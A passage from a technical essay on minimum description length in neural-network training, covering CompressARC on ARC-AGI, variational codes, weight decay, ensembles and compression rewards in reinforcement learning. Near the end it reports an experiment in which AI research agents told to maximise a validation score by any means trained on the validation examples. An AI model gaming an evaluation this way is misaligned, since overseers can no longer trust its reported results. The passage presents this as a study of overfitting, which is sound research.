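A program that prints the puzzle has to contain the network's weights, but the loss doesn't include their length. Listing a puzzle with seven known ten-by-ten grids directly takes about 2,300 bits, at 3.3 bits per cell for ten possible colours. The network would take 76,000 bits even at one bit per weight.

Liao and Gu acknowledge this in the paper and call it "somewhat reckless". Their derivation does include a charge for the weights, which under reasonable assumptions becomes an L2 penalty, the kind that the linguists reject as a measure of length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Liao and Gu write of this penalty, "Maybe it matters, but we don't know." ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, and its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), both describe the method as using "decoder regularization", a charge on these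 weights. The derivation includes that charge, but the method that produced the scores left it out.

Information can therefore move from the latent input, where it adds to the loss, into the weights, where it doesn't. Liao and Gu think they saw this happen in a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape. Between steps 600 and 1,000, one part of $z$ lost most of its information, but the answer stayed the same. They believe the network had memorised which cells were light blue.

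They also found that the method worked better when errors counted for more than the latent input, which further weakens the charge on $z$. Training therefore did not minimise the length of any complete message. Leaving the weights uncharged did no obvious damage, though, since accuracy on the evaluation puzzles stayed between 19% and 22% in the second half of training, with only a slight fall at the end.

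A shared network would make an accurate count easier. If all 400 evaluation puzzles used one set of weights, one bit per weight would come to only 190 bits per puzzle. Liao and Gu suggest sharing weights but didn't try it, because training on all the puzzles at once would have slowed their research.

### Charge or architecture

As a baseline, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on one puzzle at a time. It solved three of the 400 evaluation puzzles, or 0.75%. The difference between 0.75% and 20% doesn't isolate the effect of the charge, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

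CompressARC's architecture treats all colours, rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples alike. A solution can treat one colour differently from another only by using information in $z$, which adds to the loss. The network also has operations designed for these puzzles, such as shifting a grid by one cell or carrying a value along a row. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design the network. They believe particular layers are responsible for particular skills, and list what the network can do, such as cropping and joining dots with lines, and what it can't, such as counting or rotating a shape. The U-Net has none of these operations. It also scored zero on every puzzle whose input and output grids differ in size, because Liao and Gu skipped those puzzles.

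The networks also differ in what they predict. The U-Net predicts outputs from inputs, while CompressARC has to reproduce both. *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* argues from MDL that encoding inputs and outputs together gives a shorter description, because one program can use their shared patterns. Reproducing both could help even without a charge on $z$, since it gives the network more grids to learn from.

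An experiment could separate these causes by running CompressARC's network without the first term of the loss, and then again with a charge on the weights. Liao and Gu's table of results includes neither version. If the version without the first term still solved close to 20% of the puzzles, the architecture would account for most of the performance. The puzzle with the coloured boxes suggests that the charge affects what the network learns, but a few case studies can't show how many of the 80 solved puzzles depend on it. CompressARC needs the kind of analysis in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which examined which component mattered most in another model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

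### Solvers without a charge on length

Several methods have scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 without penalising description length. The Tiny Recursive Model, which uses a network of 7 million weights to revise its answer repeatedly, scored 45%, according to ARC Prize. VARC, which treats the puzzles as images, scored about 60%. According to *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, VARC trains on the full training set and extra synthetic puzzles, then on the examples in each new puzzle. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on each cell.

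These scores show that a high score doesn't require an explicit charge, but the charge may still help when a network has only one puzzle to learn from. The nearest comparison is a version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model that trained only on the evaluation puzzles, without their answers, and scored 31% according to Liao and Gu. It still had hundreds of puzzles to learn from, while each CompressARC network had one. Liao and Gu also list a hand-written search over possible rules that scored 40% without any training, though on a different, private set of puzzles. Human knowledge of what these puzzles are like can evidently replace much of the training, and CompressARC's architecture also contains much of that knowledge.

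ARC-AGI-1 is no longer a hard test for the best systems. OpenAI's o3, a large language model, scored 87.5% on it in 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4% and the Tiny Recursive Model 8%, while the best verified system in December 2025, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54%. Large models have improved a lot since then. ARC Prize warned that such models had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. One of them used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant. Their scores therefore can't show how much a charge on description length helps a network that starts with no data at all.

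## Whether such an objective can be optimised

Training a network with a penalty on its description length can fail because either the objective gives its best score to a bad network, or it favours a good network that training never finds. Hinton and van Camp ran into the first problem when the network with the shortest total description always guessed the average. Fixing it requires a different code or a different weight on the penalty, whereas the second problem requires a better search. Both can produce the same poor test result, but researchers can tell them apart by comparing the trained network's score on the objective with that of a golden network, one known to be good.

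### A short solution that training misses

Shaw and colleagues made this comparison for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained a small transformer with 42 layers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols and tested it on strings of 21 to 40. Their objective was a variational code with a learned mixture of Gaussians as its prior, the kind they had proved can be asymptotically optimal. They also wrote a parity program and compiled it into weights for the same kind of transformer. Each layer of the compiled network reads one symbol and flips a stored bit if the symbol is a 1.

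| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss only | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | With the charge | 2.8 million | 236 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | With the charge | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right, so fitting the data was not the obstacle. But with description length in the objective, the trained network's description was over 3,000 times as long as the hand-built one's. A useless network with every weight at zero would have scored better than the trained one, because its weights take almost no bits and giving each answer a probability of ½ takes one bit per label, or 100,000 bits in total. The 60.4% is therefore not evidence of how well short networks generalise, because training never produced one.

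The result also depended on the optimiser. The 2.8 million bits came from training with Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 2.4 million bits for the weights, but it needed 158,000 bits for the labels, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on longer strings was 49.6%.

The experiment shows that the search failed, but it doesn't fully rule out a fault in the objective. The 870 bits are only an upper limit on the minimum, and some shorter network might fit the training strings and fail on longer ones. Hand-built networks can be far from the shortest. A search that Abudy and colleagues started from their hand-built network for nested sums cut the network's description from 967 bits to 431 without lengthening the encoding of the training data.

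### How the prior collapses

To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues tried a much easier task, copying four bits from input to output. The network had two layers and 148 weights and biases, all sharing one prior with three adjustable Gaussian peaks. In the hand-built solution, every weight is 0, 20 or −10. If the prior has a narrow peak at each of these values, encoding a weight takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the share of weights with the same value. Zeros make up 81% of the weights and take about 0.3 bits each, while the eight weights of 20 take about 4.2.

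They then trained the network from random weights with five different strengths of the charge:

| Strength of the charge | Bits for the weights | Bits for the data | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2,640 | 2,640 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1,900 | 1,930 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 337 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 288 | 54 | 342 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 298 | 51 | 349 | 100% |
| Hand-built network | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100% |

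A strong compression penalty removed the information from the weights before the network had learned to copy. With a weak penalty, the network learned to copy, but its weights took two to three times as many bits as the hand-built ones.

In the trained network, the prior had collapsed into a single peak, which Shaw and colleagues consider a possible cause of the failure. Such a collapse could sustain itself. Random starting weights are spread over a continuous range, and one broad peak describes them well. Under a broad peak, moving a weight to a value that other weights share saves no bits. The objective therefore doesn't push the weights to cluster, and without clusters it doesn't push the peaks apart.

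Shaw and colleagues recommend trying other codes with similar guarantees, or training procedures that discourage the collapse. Other researchers have tried several ways to make the search easier, but each involves a trade-off.

### Genetic search

The genetic algorithm that Abudy and colleagues used can minimise the exact code length, but it scales poorly. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, on networks whose descriptions are shorter than a paragraph of text. Their gradient descent experiments finished in under an hour on a personal computer. They suggest either developing faster hardware and software for this kind of search or finding a smooth substitute for the code length that gradient descent can minimise.

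### Counting the active weights

One substitute is the number of weights that aren't zero. If every weight takes the same number of bits, the description length is roughly proportional to this count. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, compared several ways of penalising it. The count itself gives gradient descent no slope to follow, because it changes only when a weight reaches zero exactly. Their most accurate method on images replaces it with

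$$\sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\beta|\theta_i|}\big).$$

With $\beta = 10$, a weight of 0.01 adds about 0.1 to this sum, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.99, and a weight of 5 adds 1. The penalty therefore pulls small weights towards zero and barely affects large ones, unlike an L2 penalty, which pulls hardest on the largest. After training, a search finds the highest threshold at which deleting all smaller weights loses no more than a chosen amount of accuracy. A second method trains with an L1 penalty, deletes the small weights, and then drops the penalty so that the remaining weights can recover their size.

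On the CIFAR images, the first method kept one in 82 of a standard network's weights, and the network's error fell by 0.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the method kept one weight in eight, and the error fell by 1.2 points.

The experiment on Wikipedia text is closer to a test of MDL, because the totals include the weights. Barth and von Petersenn started from a transformer with 308 million weights. Trained without a penalty on 300 megabytes of text, it gave a total of 1,270 megabytes, so they also trained smaller transformers without a penalty. The table gives the best total in each group, in megabytes:

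| Text | Conventional compressor | Transformer without penalty | Transformer with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 195 | 70 | 61 |
| 1,232 | 802 | 254 | 214 |
| 6,160 | 4,010 | 1,080 | 971 |

The penalty shortened the total by 10% to 16% compared with the best unpenalised transformer. Some of that lead might disappear with a better choice of size, since the comparison included only three sizes without a penalty. But small transformers trained without a penalty also did worse than large ones that the penalty had reduced to the same number of weights. Starting with a large network and shrinking it seems to reach solutions that training a small one directly misses.

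In another experiment, a large network learned from noisy data that a small network had generated. As the penalty grew, the error on new data first fell and then rose. The network with the lowest error was slightly larger than the one with the shortest total description, so minimising that description exactly would have made the network slightly too small.

Barth and von Petersenn acknowledge that the count misses symmetries and algorithmic patterns among the weights. In the earlier task of counting inputs, for example, 100 weights of exactly 1 count the same as 100 unrelated numbers. The penalty can be optimised at scale partly because it is a less demanding target than the code that Shaw and colleagues wanted to minimise.

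### Better variational optimisers

Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that variational codes compress poorly, but optimisers for variational learning have improved since. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called IVON, which keeps a mean and a spread for every weight. At each step it samples a set of weights from these distributions, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the means and to estimate how sharply the loss curves. IVON narrows a weight's spread where the loss curves sharply, because the weight must be set more precisely there.

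In the experiments, the largest language model had the GPT-2 architecture and 773 million weights. After training on 49 billion tokens, it reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON, compared with 13.0 with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token, so the difference is about 0.045 bits out of 3.7. On ImageNet, accuracy was 77.5% with IVON, 75.2% with AdamW and 76.6% with stochastic gradient descent. Training the smaller language models took about a fifth longer with IVON than with AdamW.

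*SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction to IVON, based on gradients from occasional large batches of data. On the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million weights, the corrected version reached a perplexity of 17.4, compared with 18.0 for IVON and 18.4 for AdamW in the same number of steps. But the correction needs more computation per step, and tripling IVON's batch size gave a similar result for the same computation.

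These results refute the belief that variational training can't work on large networks. However, perplexity and accuracy don't measure whether it finds short descriptions. IVON's prior is a single Gaussian centred on zero, and the weight decay sets its width. So IVON has the single peak that Shaw and colleagues suspect caused their failure, and it can't give shared values short codes. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of prior to fine-tune a language model with three billion weights. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to flat minima, but flatness is only one way a network can be simple.

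Users of IVON also often set a very small penalty on model complexity. IVON minimises the average loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior divided by a number $\lambda$, which matches the variational code when $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples. Shen and colleagues mostly used that value, but *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) describes $\lambda = 10^9$ as common. With a million examples, a bit used to describe the model then counts only a thousandth as much as a bit used to describe the data. The paper uses IVON's random variation in the weights to make language models try more varied solutions during reinforcement learning. Average scores on mathematics tests rose from 43.0 to 44.0 for one model with seven billion weights and from 45.4 to 46.9 for another, but these gains are a benefit of exploration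 and don't show that compression helps.

IVON can also be unstable on small problems. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested IVON on a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples. Training broke down on 14 of 20 random seeds, even with settings chosen by an exhaustive search. Shen and colleagues had warned that a small $\lambda$ can make training unstable, and they raised $\lambda$ when fine-tuning on very small datasets. This limitation is awkward for MDL because the complexity penalty should matter most when data are scarce.

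### Searching for programs and prompts

Instead of looking for short weights, researchers can search directly for a short program, whose length is exact and easy to count. Shaw and colleagues cite cases where preferring short programs or grammars led to strong generalisation. But every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Trying every program of up to 30 bits takes about two billion attempts, and even the one-line program for tails at every tenth toss is 184 bits long. Schmidhuber's search succeeded on the counting task because a four-symbol program was enough.

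A prompt can serve as the program, with a fixed transformer as its interpreter. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to encode, plus a few bits for its length. Shaw and colleagues show that, for their transformers, searching over such prompts nearly preserves the guarantee. The shortest description exceeds the ideal by at most the logarithm of the maximum prompt length, plus a constant.

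They haven't extended this result to pretrained language models, where prompt search is most practical. For these models, the 312 bits exclude the model itself, which amounts to treating it as the reference machine. That is reasonable if many tasks share the model, but much of what looks like a short rule may then be knowledge stored in the model's weights. The search also cannot change what the interpreter can do.

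### An obstacle of principle or of method

No program can find the exact minimum of a universal code, for the same reason that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. But this doesn't explain the failures on parity and copying, because a transformer with a fixed size and limited weight precision has a finite number of settings, and a program could in principle find the shortest description by trying them all. In both tasks, the researchers also already had a far better solution that the network could represent.

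Finding the exact minimum of a penalised count of active weights is also intractable in the worst case. Barth and von Petersenn still obtained useful results from approximations, so a learner may not need the exact minimum.

More seriously, good short solutions may be isolated, with no downhill path to them from a typical starting point, as in the earlier parity example with a hidden subset. Liao and Gu's observation that CompressARC never recovered a lost part of its latent input also suggests that a compression penalty can push a network into states it can't leave. However, Shaw and colleagues made their compiled parity network more robust to noise by scaling up its weights. The solution therefore occupies a region of some size, but training may still be unable to reach it from random weights.

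The copying task suggests that the difficulty lies in present optimisation methods, since the model has only 148 weights and ordinary training solves the task easily. Shaw and colleagues tried only some starting values for the prior, and they suggest trying other optimisers and varying the strength of the compression penalty during training, as Hinton and van Camp did. If starting the prior with separate peaks, or keeping them apart during training, reduced the total from 337 bits to about 99, that would show that the collapse of the peaks explains the excess.

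The evidence on parity isn't enough to choose between the two. Shaw and colleagues started training either from the hand-built solution or from random weights. Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the hand-built weights would show how far from the solution training can start and still reach it.

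## Practical substitutes: weight decay, ensembles and compressible behaviour

Gradient descent has trouble finding a short description even for a network with 148 weights, so larger projects discourage complexity in cruder ways. The most common is weight decay, which standard recipes for language models use in small amounts. Much stronger weight decay helps when text is scarce, and averaging the predictions of many models helps even more. Neither method measures description length. Other researchers have limited it directly, but for an agent's actions or its research strategies instead of a network's weights.

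### Heavy weight decay on scarce text

The compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from general text, grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (ICLR 2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how to train a model when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), repeating the text several times.

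The first experiments used the usual weight decay of 0.1, with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each model size. With too many passes, the models overfit, and the loss on held-out text rose while the training loss kept falling. The model with 1.4 billion weights also did worse than the one with 600 million.

Then they tuned the weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With these values, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and closely followed

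$$\text{loss} \approx 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. Kim and colleagues later trained models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion weights, and the formula predicted their losses to within 0.01. With the usual weight decay, models of these sizes overfitted.

The formula implies that even an infinitely large model would not get below a loss of 3.43. The best loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimated how many times as much text the usual recipe would need to match the new one. This ratio, which they call data efficiency, was 2.29 for the estimated limit and 2.09 for the 1.4-billion-weight model they trained.

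The best weight decay rose with the size of the model and fell with the amount of text. A penalty on description length should behave roughly this way, because the bits needed to describe the model matter less as data accumulate. But heavy weight decay also made the loss fall more slowly at first and then drop quickly near the end of training, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation. Extra weight decay also did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training a finished language model on mathematical text.

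Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest on the same problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. While preparing a baseline, Q Labs found that a model with 1.4 billion weights beat one with 2.7 billion unless the regularisation was strong enough. With a weight decay of 1.6, larger models did better again, and dropout improved the result further. (By April 2026 a 1.4-billion-weight model held the record for one-hour runs, but a time limit gives smaller models an advantage.)

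Q Labs speculates that larger models have "a strong simplicity bias, amplified by regularization". That would fit the view that the architecture already favours short descriptions and needs only a slight push towards them. But the contest ranks models by loss and does not measure their description length, so its results can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as that heavy weight decay might simply make the text harder to memorise.

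### What weight decay leaves out

The linguists objected to weight decay because a small weight can have many digits. Rescaling gives another reason why smaller weights don't mean a shorter description. Many networks adjust a layer's output to a standard size before using it. Halving every weight in such a layer doesn't change what the network computes, but it cuts the layer's L2 penalty to a quarter. The halved weights are also twice as close together, so the sender has to state each one to an extra binary digit. This uses up the bit saved by the smaller range, so the description stays the same length.

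The models in these experiments are also very long under a simple code. At 16 bits each, 1.4 billion weights take 22 billion bits. Encoding the 200 million training tokens with the model takes about one billion more, at the held-out loss. Listing the tokens without a model, at 20 bits each, would take only four billion. Choosing the shortest description would therefore rule out the best single model in the main experiment if its weights were listed this way, and a larger model would exceed the plain list by even more.

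A better code might give a different result. Barth and von Petersenn deleted most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, and networks trained with heavy weight decay may be just as compressible, but Kim and colleagues didn't compress theirs. Their results show that strong weight decay prevents overfitting when text is scarce, much as it speeds up grokking in small networks. They don't show that it works by shortening the model's description.

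### Ensembles do better than one large model

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Kim and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, then averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

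The table compares the three approaches at 200 million tokens. The lowest losses for heavy weight decay and for ensembles are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the ensemble figure also assumes infinitely many models. Kim and colleagues advise treating these figures as rough estimates.

| Method | Lowest loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
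|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Ensembles with weight decay | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The best model in the last row is an ensemble of five, each with 1.4 billion weights. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar ratios, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more text. Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so applying the curves to them is a long extrapolation.

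The gains carried over to three question-answering tests: PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). The best model with the usual weight decay averaged 55.3%, the largest model with heavy weight decay 60.7% and the best ensemble 64.4%. Kim and colleagues settled on their methods before looking at any of these tests, so they couldn't have tuned the methods to them. On a wider set of seven tests, the best ensemble beat the best model with the usual weight decay by 7 points.

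Ensembles helped even where extra weight decay hadn't. An ensemble of eight models, each trained further on four billion tokens of the mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

Kim and colleagues explain the gain with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. When several features of the data are each enough to give the answer, a network tends to learn only one of them, and networks with different random starts learn different ones. Averaging then combines the features. Two observations fit this account. The best ensembles had members trained with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model, so each member overfitted more than a single model should. And when Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as if they were one network, the result was only 0.02 better than a single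 model, so the models evidently have to learn independently.

### Putting the ensemble back into one model

An ensemble of eight models needs eight times as much computation for every prediction as a single model. Kim and colleagues removed most of this computation by distillation, which trains a new "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Their teacher, an ensemble of eight models with 300 million weights each, generated new text. They then trained a student with 300 million weights on a mixture of nine parts generated text to one part original text.

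The ensemble's loss was 3.32, and the student's was 3.36. The best model of the student's size trained without distillation had a loss of 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of its weights. The student averaged 62.2% on the three question-answering tests.

A single model could even teach a student of its own size, with the student reaching a loss of 3.44 compared with the teacher's 3.71. The student had to train on the original text as well as the generated text, because a student trained only on generated text ended with a loss of 4.07.

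These results are some evidence against the idea that small weights cause good generalisation. The student distilled from the ensemble did best with the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, yet it beat the estimated limit for single models trained with heavy weight decay. They also show that one network of moderate size can represent most of what the ensemble learned, although training directly on the scarce text doesn't find that network. The parity experiment had the same pattern.

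### A population of models

In the Slowrun contest, averaging eight copies of the baseline model lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.264. By March 2026, Q Labs reported tenfold data efficiency. Its ensemble, with 18 billion weights in total, trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on one billion tokens.

A successor method from June 2026 takes its inspiration from Solomonoff. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, argue that someone with plenty of compute should explore many hypotheses that explain the data and weight their predictions, instead of refining one model long after it has stopped improving. Training each model from scratch is wasteful, so their method collects many models from a few long runs:

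1. It starts two models from different random weights. In every cycle of two passes over the text, it raises the learning rate, which moves the model away from its current solution, and then lowers the rate so that the model settles into a new one. Weight decay moves in the opposite direction. The method saves a copy at the end of each cycle, which gives 128 copies after 256 passes in total.
2. After a warm-up period, it trains each model to match the predictions of the last saved copy from the same run, as well as to predict the text.
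3. It gives each copy $i$ a weight $w_i$ in the final average, choosing the weights that minimise the loss of the combined prediction on held-out text,
$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}\Big),$$
where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that copy $i$ gives to the correct token at position $t$.

The baseline was a plain average of eight independent models. All the models have 1.8 billion weights.

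| Method | Total passes over the text | Loss | Data efficiency | Average on three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent models | 256 | 3.048 | 10 | 64.4% |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12 | 65.7% |
| q0 with five longer runs | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 | 66.0% |

The method needed about 56 passes to match the baseline's loss, or about 67 if it could combine only eight copies. Without the second step, learning from earlier copies, its loss after 256 passes was 3.028, so that step accounts for more than half of the method's lead over the baseline.

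### Averaging explanations or finding a better one

In theory, averaging over hypotheses has a far better worst-case guarantee than selecting the shortest one. The ensemble experiments don't test this, because they compare averaging with a single network found by gradient descent. None of them included the shortest network that fits the text, or anything close to it.

The averaging is not Solomonoff's either. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute Kolmogorov complexity and use performance on held-out text in its place. Solomonoff's rule would give copy $i$ a weight proportional to

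$$2^{-|i|}\prod_t p_{i,t},$$

where $|i|$ is its description length. The copies all have the same architecture, so a code that lists their weights gives them equal lengths, and only the product can separate them. Over a million tokens, a copy whose loss is higher by just 0.001 per token ends up with $e^{-1000}$ times the weight of its rival. Solomonoff's rule would therefore put almost all the weight on one copy, and there would be no ensemble left.

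The method instead looks for copies that make different mistakes. Suppose model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at the next, and model B does the reverse. Each has a total loss of 3.5 bits. Model C gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 both times, for a total loss of 2.6 bits, so it is the best single model. But the average of A and B gives 0.5 both times, for a total loss of only 2 bits. Similarly, when Mandal and colleagues kept the eight real copies with the largest weights, only two of them were among the eight with the lowest individual loss.

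A mixture can outperform the individual models in this way because none of them is right, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's polynomial example. An advocate of MDL could reply that the mixture is also a hypothesis, and that a learner should adopt it if it saves more bits than its description requires. Distillation strengthens this reply because it produces a single network with most of the mixture's advantage.

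Whether an ensemble counts as a long description depends on the code. If the code includes the weights, the Slowrun ensemble's 18 billion weights take 288 billion bits at 16 bits each, while the text encoded using its predictions takes less than half a billion. The prequential code sends no weights, so it is shorter for whichever method predicts better as the data accumulate. Kim and colleagues estimated that their ensembles were more than five times as data-efficient as the usual recipe at every amount of text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, so the ensembles would give the shorter prequential code over that range.

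These experiments are therefore evidence against choosing a model by the size or number of its weights, but not against preferring short descriptions in general. They also support combining different models when training can't find a single good one.

### Rewarding actions that compress

A network's description length is hard to measure, so another approach is to measure the description length of its behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) applied this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They reasoned that, because running and walking consist of repeated movements, a preference for repetitive actions would help an agent find good solutions sooner.

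They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a small bonus for varied actions. One of their agents, LZ-SAC, also uses LZ4, an ordinary file compressor. After each action $a_t$, it receives

$$r_t - \alpha\,\big[\ell(\text{recent actions and } a_t) - \ell(\text{recent actions})\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the task, $\ell$ is the length after compression and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that continues a pattern adds little to the compressed record, so the agent loses little reward for it. Their other agent, SPAC, replaces the compressor with a small transformer that learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones. The less probable the transformer considered the action, the larger the penalty.

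Saanum and colleagues tested the agents on eight tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged walker run. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC on most of them, often reached a higher final return (total reward), and at worst matched it. Reducing SAC's bonus for varied actions didn't close the gap, so LZ-SAC's advantage didn't come only from acting less randomly.

SPAC learned the simplest behaviour. In the running task it kept one joint's control signal constant and switched others back and forth in a regular rhythm. It did best on two tasks, but on the hopping, running and walking tasks it reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return. Saanum and colleagues think SPAC's penalty was harsher because a transformer has to learn a pattern before it can predict it, whereas LZ4 detects a repetition immediately. This would be a small example of compression pressure harming performance.

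The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on return. When the researchers added random noise to what the agents observed, LZ-SAC still had the highest average return at every noise level. But its return fell to 28% of its noise-free level, and SAC's fell to 30%. SPAC lost a smaller share of its return than either. LZ-SAC's lead over SAC under noise therefore seems to come from its higher return without noise, although Saanum and colleagues also credit the preference for simple sequences.

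In a further test, the agents took 15 actions normally and then had to continue without seeing anything. LZ4 alone selected the remaining actions, favouring those that would add least to the compressed record. On the running tasks, this did almost as well as SPAC's trained transformer, so a preference for repetition is evidently a good starting guess for running.

Rewarding compressible actions would be a poor choice for other problems, because a compressible record of actions is different from a short rule for choosing them. A thermostat follows a very short rule, but it switches on and off irregularly when the weather is irregular. A timer that turns the heating on at six every morning has a highly compressible record but ignores the temperature. A reward for compressible actions favours the timer. Such a reward helps when observations are noisy, but it could make an agent less reliable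 when it has to react to something unexpected.

The penalty also leaves out the description length of the sequence model itself. Saanum and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful sequence model could learn to predict complicated actions, which would then count as simple. They suggest penalising the model's description length too, but this brings back the original problem of measuring a network's length.

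### Research strategies in a few tokens

A later experiment applies a length limit to a more complex behaviour, that of an AI agent doing machine-learning research. Such an agent writes training code, runs it, checks the result on a validation set and decides what to try next. After hundreds of attempts, its best score might reflect luck with that validation set. Human researchers run the same risk when they compete on one benchmark for years, yet earlier studies found that improvements on old benchmarks mostly carry over to new test data.

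Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether this is because successful strategies have short descriptions. They used Claude models in three roles on eight datasets, ranging from census records to images and text. An "explorer" searched for a good model using validation scores. A "compressor" described the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" then wrote its own code, given only this description and the training data.

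With 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty description, it did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the tokens carried useful information. In one language-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Sixteen tokens of shorthand, such as "12L d768" for 12 layers of width 768, were enough to reproduce the result, but performance dropped sharply with eight.

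The Occam bound applies to strategies this short, but it is loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows a gap of 19 percentage points between validation accuracy and true accuracy when there are 5,000 validation examples, and 6 points when there are 50,000.

Bertran and colleagues got a tighter guarantee by telling the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million feedback records are possible by the seventh improvement, so the explorer's final choice depends on at most about 24 bits of information about the validation set. On five classification datasets, the resulting margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, the explorer did at least as well on fresh data as it had with full scores.

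The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Many of the explorers trained on the validation examples, and in 38 of 102 cases the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens, reproducers failed to match the explorer in all 38 of these cases, but in only 6 of the other 64.

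A failed reproduction is therefore a useful warning sign of overfitting, but it isn't clean evidence about description length. The reproducer had no validation examples, so it couldn't have copied the strategy "train on the validation examples" however many tokens it received. Bertran and colleagues recognise this. Repeating the test with much longer descriptions would help to separate the effect of the length limit from that of withholding the data.

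The short descriptions also depend on a very large reference machine. "12L d768" is enough only for a reproducer that can already build and train a transformer. If the reproducer had itself been trained on the validation data, information about that data could bypass the 32 tokens, a risk that Bertran and colleagues could not fully exclude. The trained networks may still have long descriptions, because the reproducer rebuilds them from the training data, much as the receiver does in the prequential code. A short strategy therefore guards against overfitting to the validation set, but not against learning a shortcut that the training and validation data share.

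The explorers' ordinary search produced compressible strategies even though nobody rewarded them for keeping their strategies short. Defenders of ordinary training would expect this, but the short description here is of the training recipe, not the network.

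## Whether the shorter model is the more reliable one

A preference for short descriptions protects a learner against patterns that hold in a sample by luck, but not against misleading patterns that hold throughout the training data, because learning those also shortens the description of the data. Researchers have tested two versions of this problem. One is the shortcut, such as the link between camels and deserts that can lead an image classifier to label a cow on sand as a camel. The other is an error that the training text repeats consistently. Unlike the malign-prior argument, neither depends on agents hidden inside programs, so both could affect ordinary networks.

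### When a feature is worth its bits

In March 2026, a group of researchers used two-part codes to predict which features of the data a network will rely on. Suppose that a model $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, and that encoding each label with its help takes $\ell(p)$ bits on average. For $N$ examples, the total is

$$L(p) + N\,\ell(p).$$

As the dataset grows, a learner that minimises this total moves from a simple model to a more complex one when the bits saved on the labels exceed the extra bits in the description, which happens at

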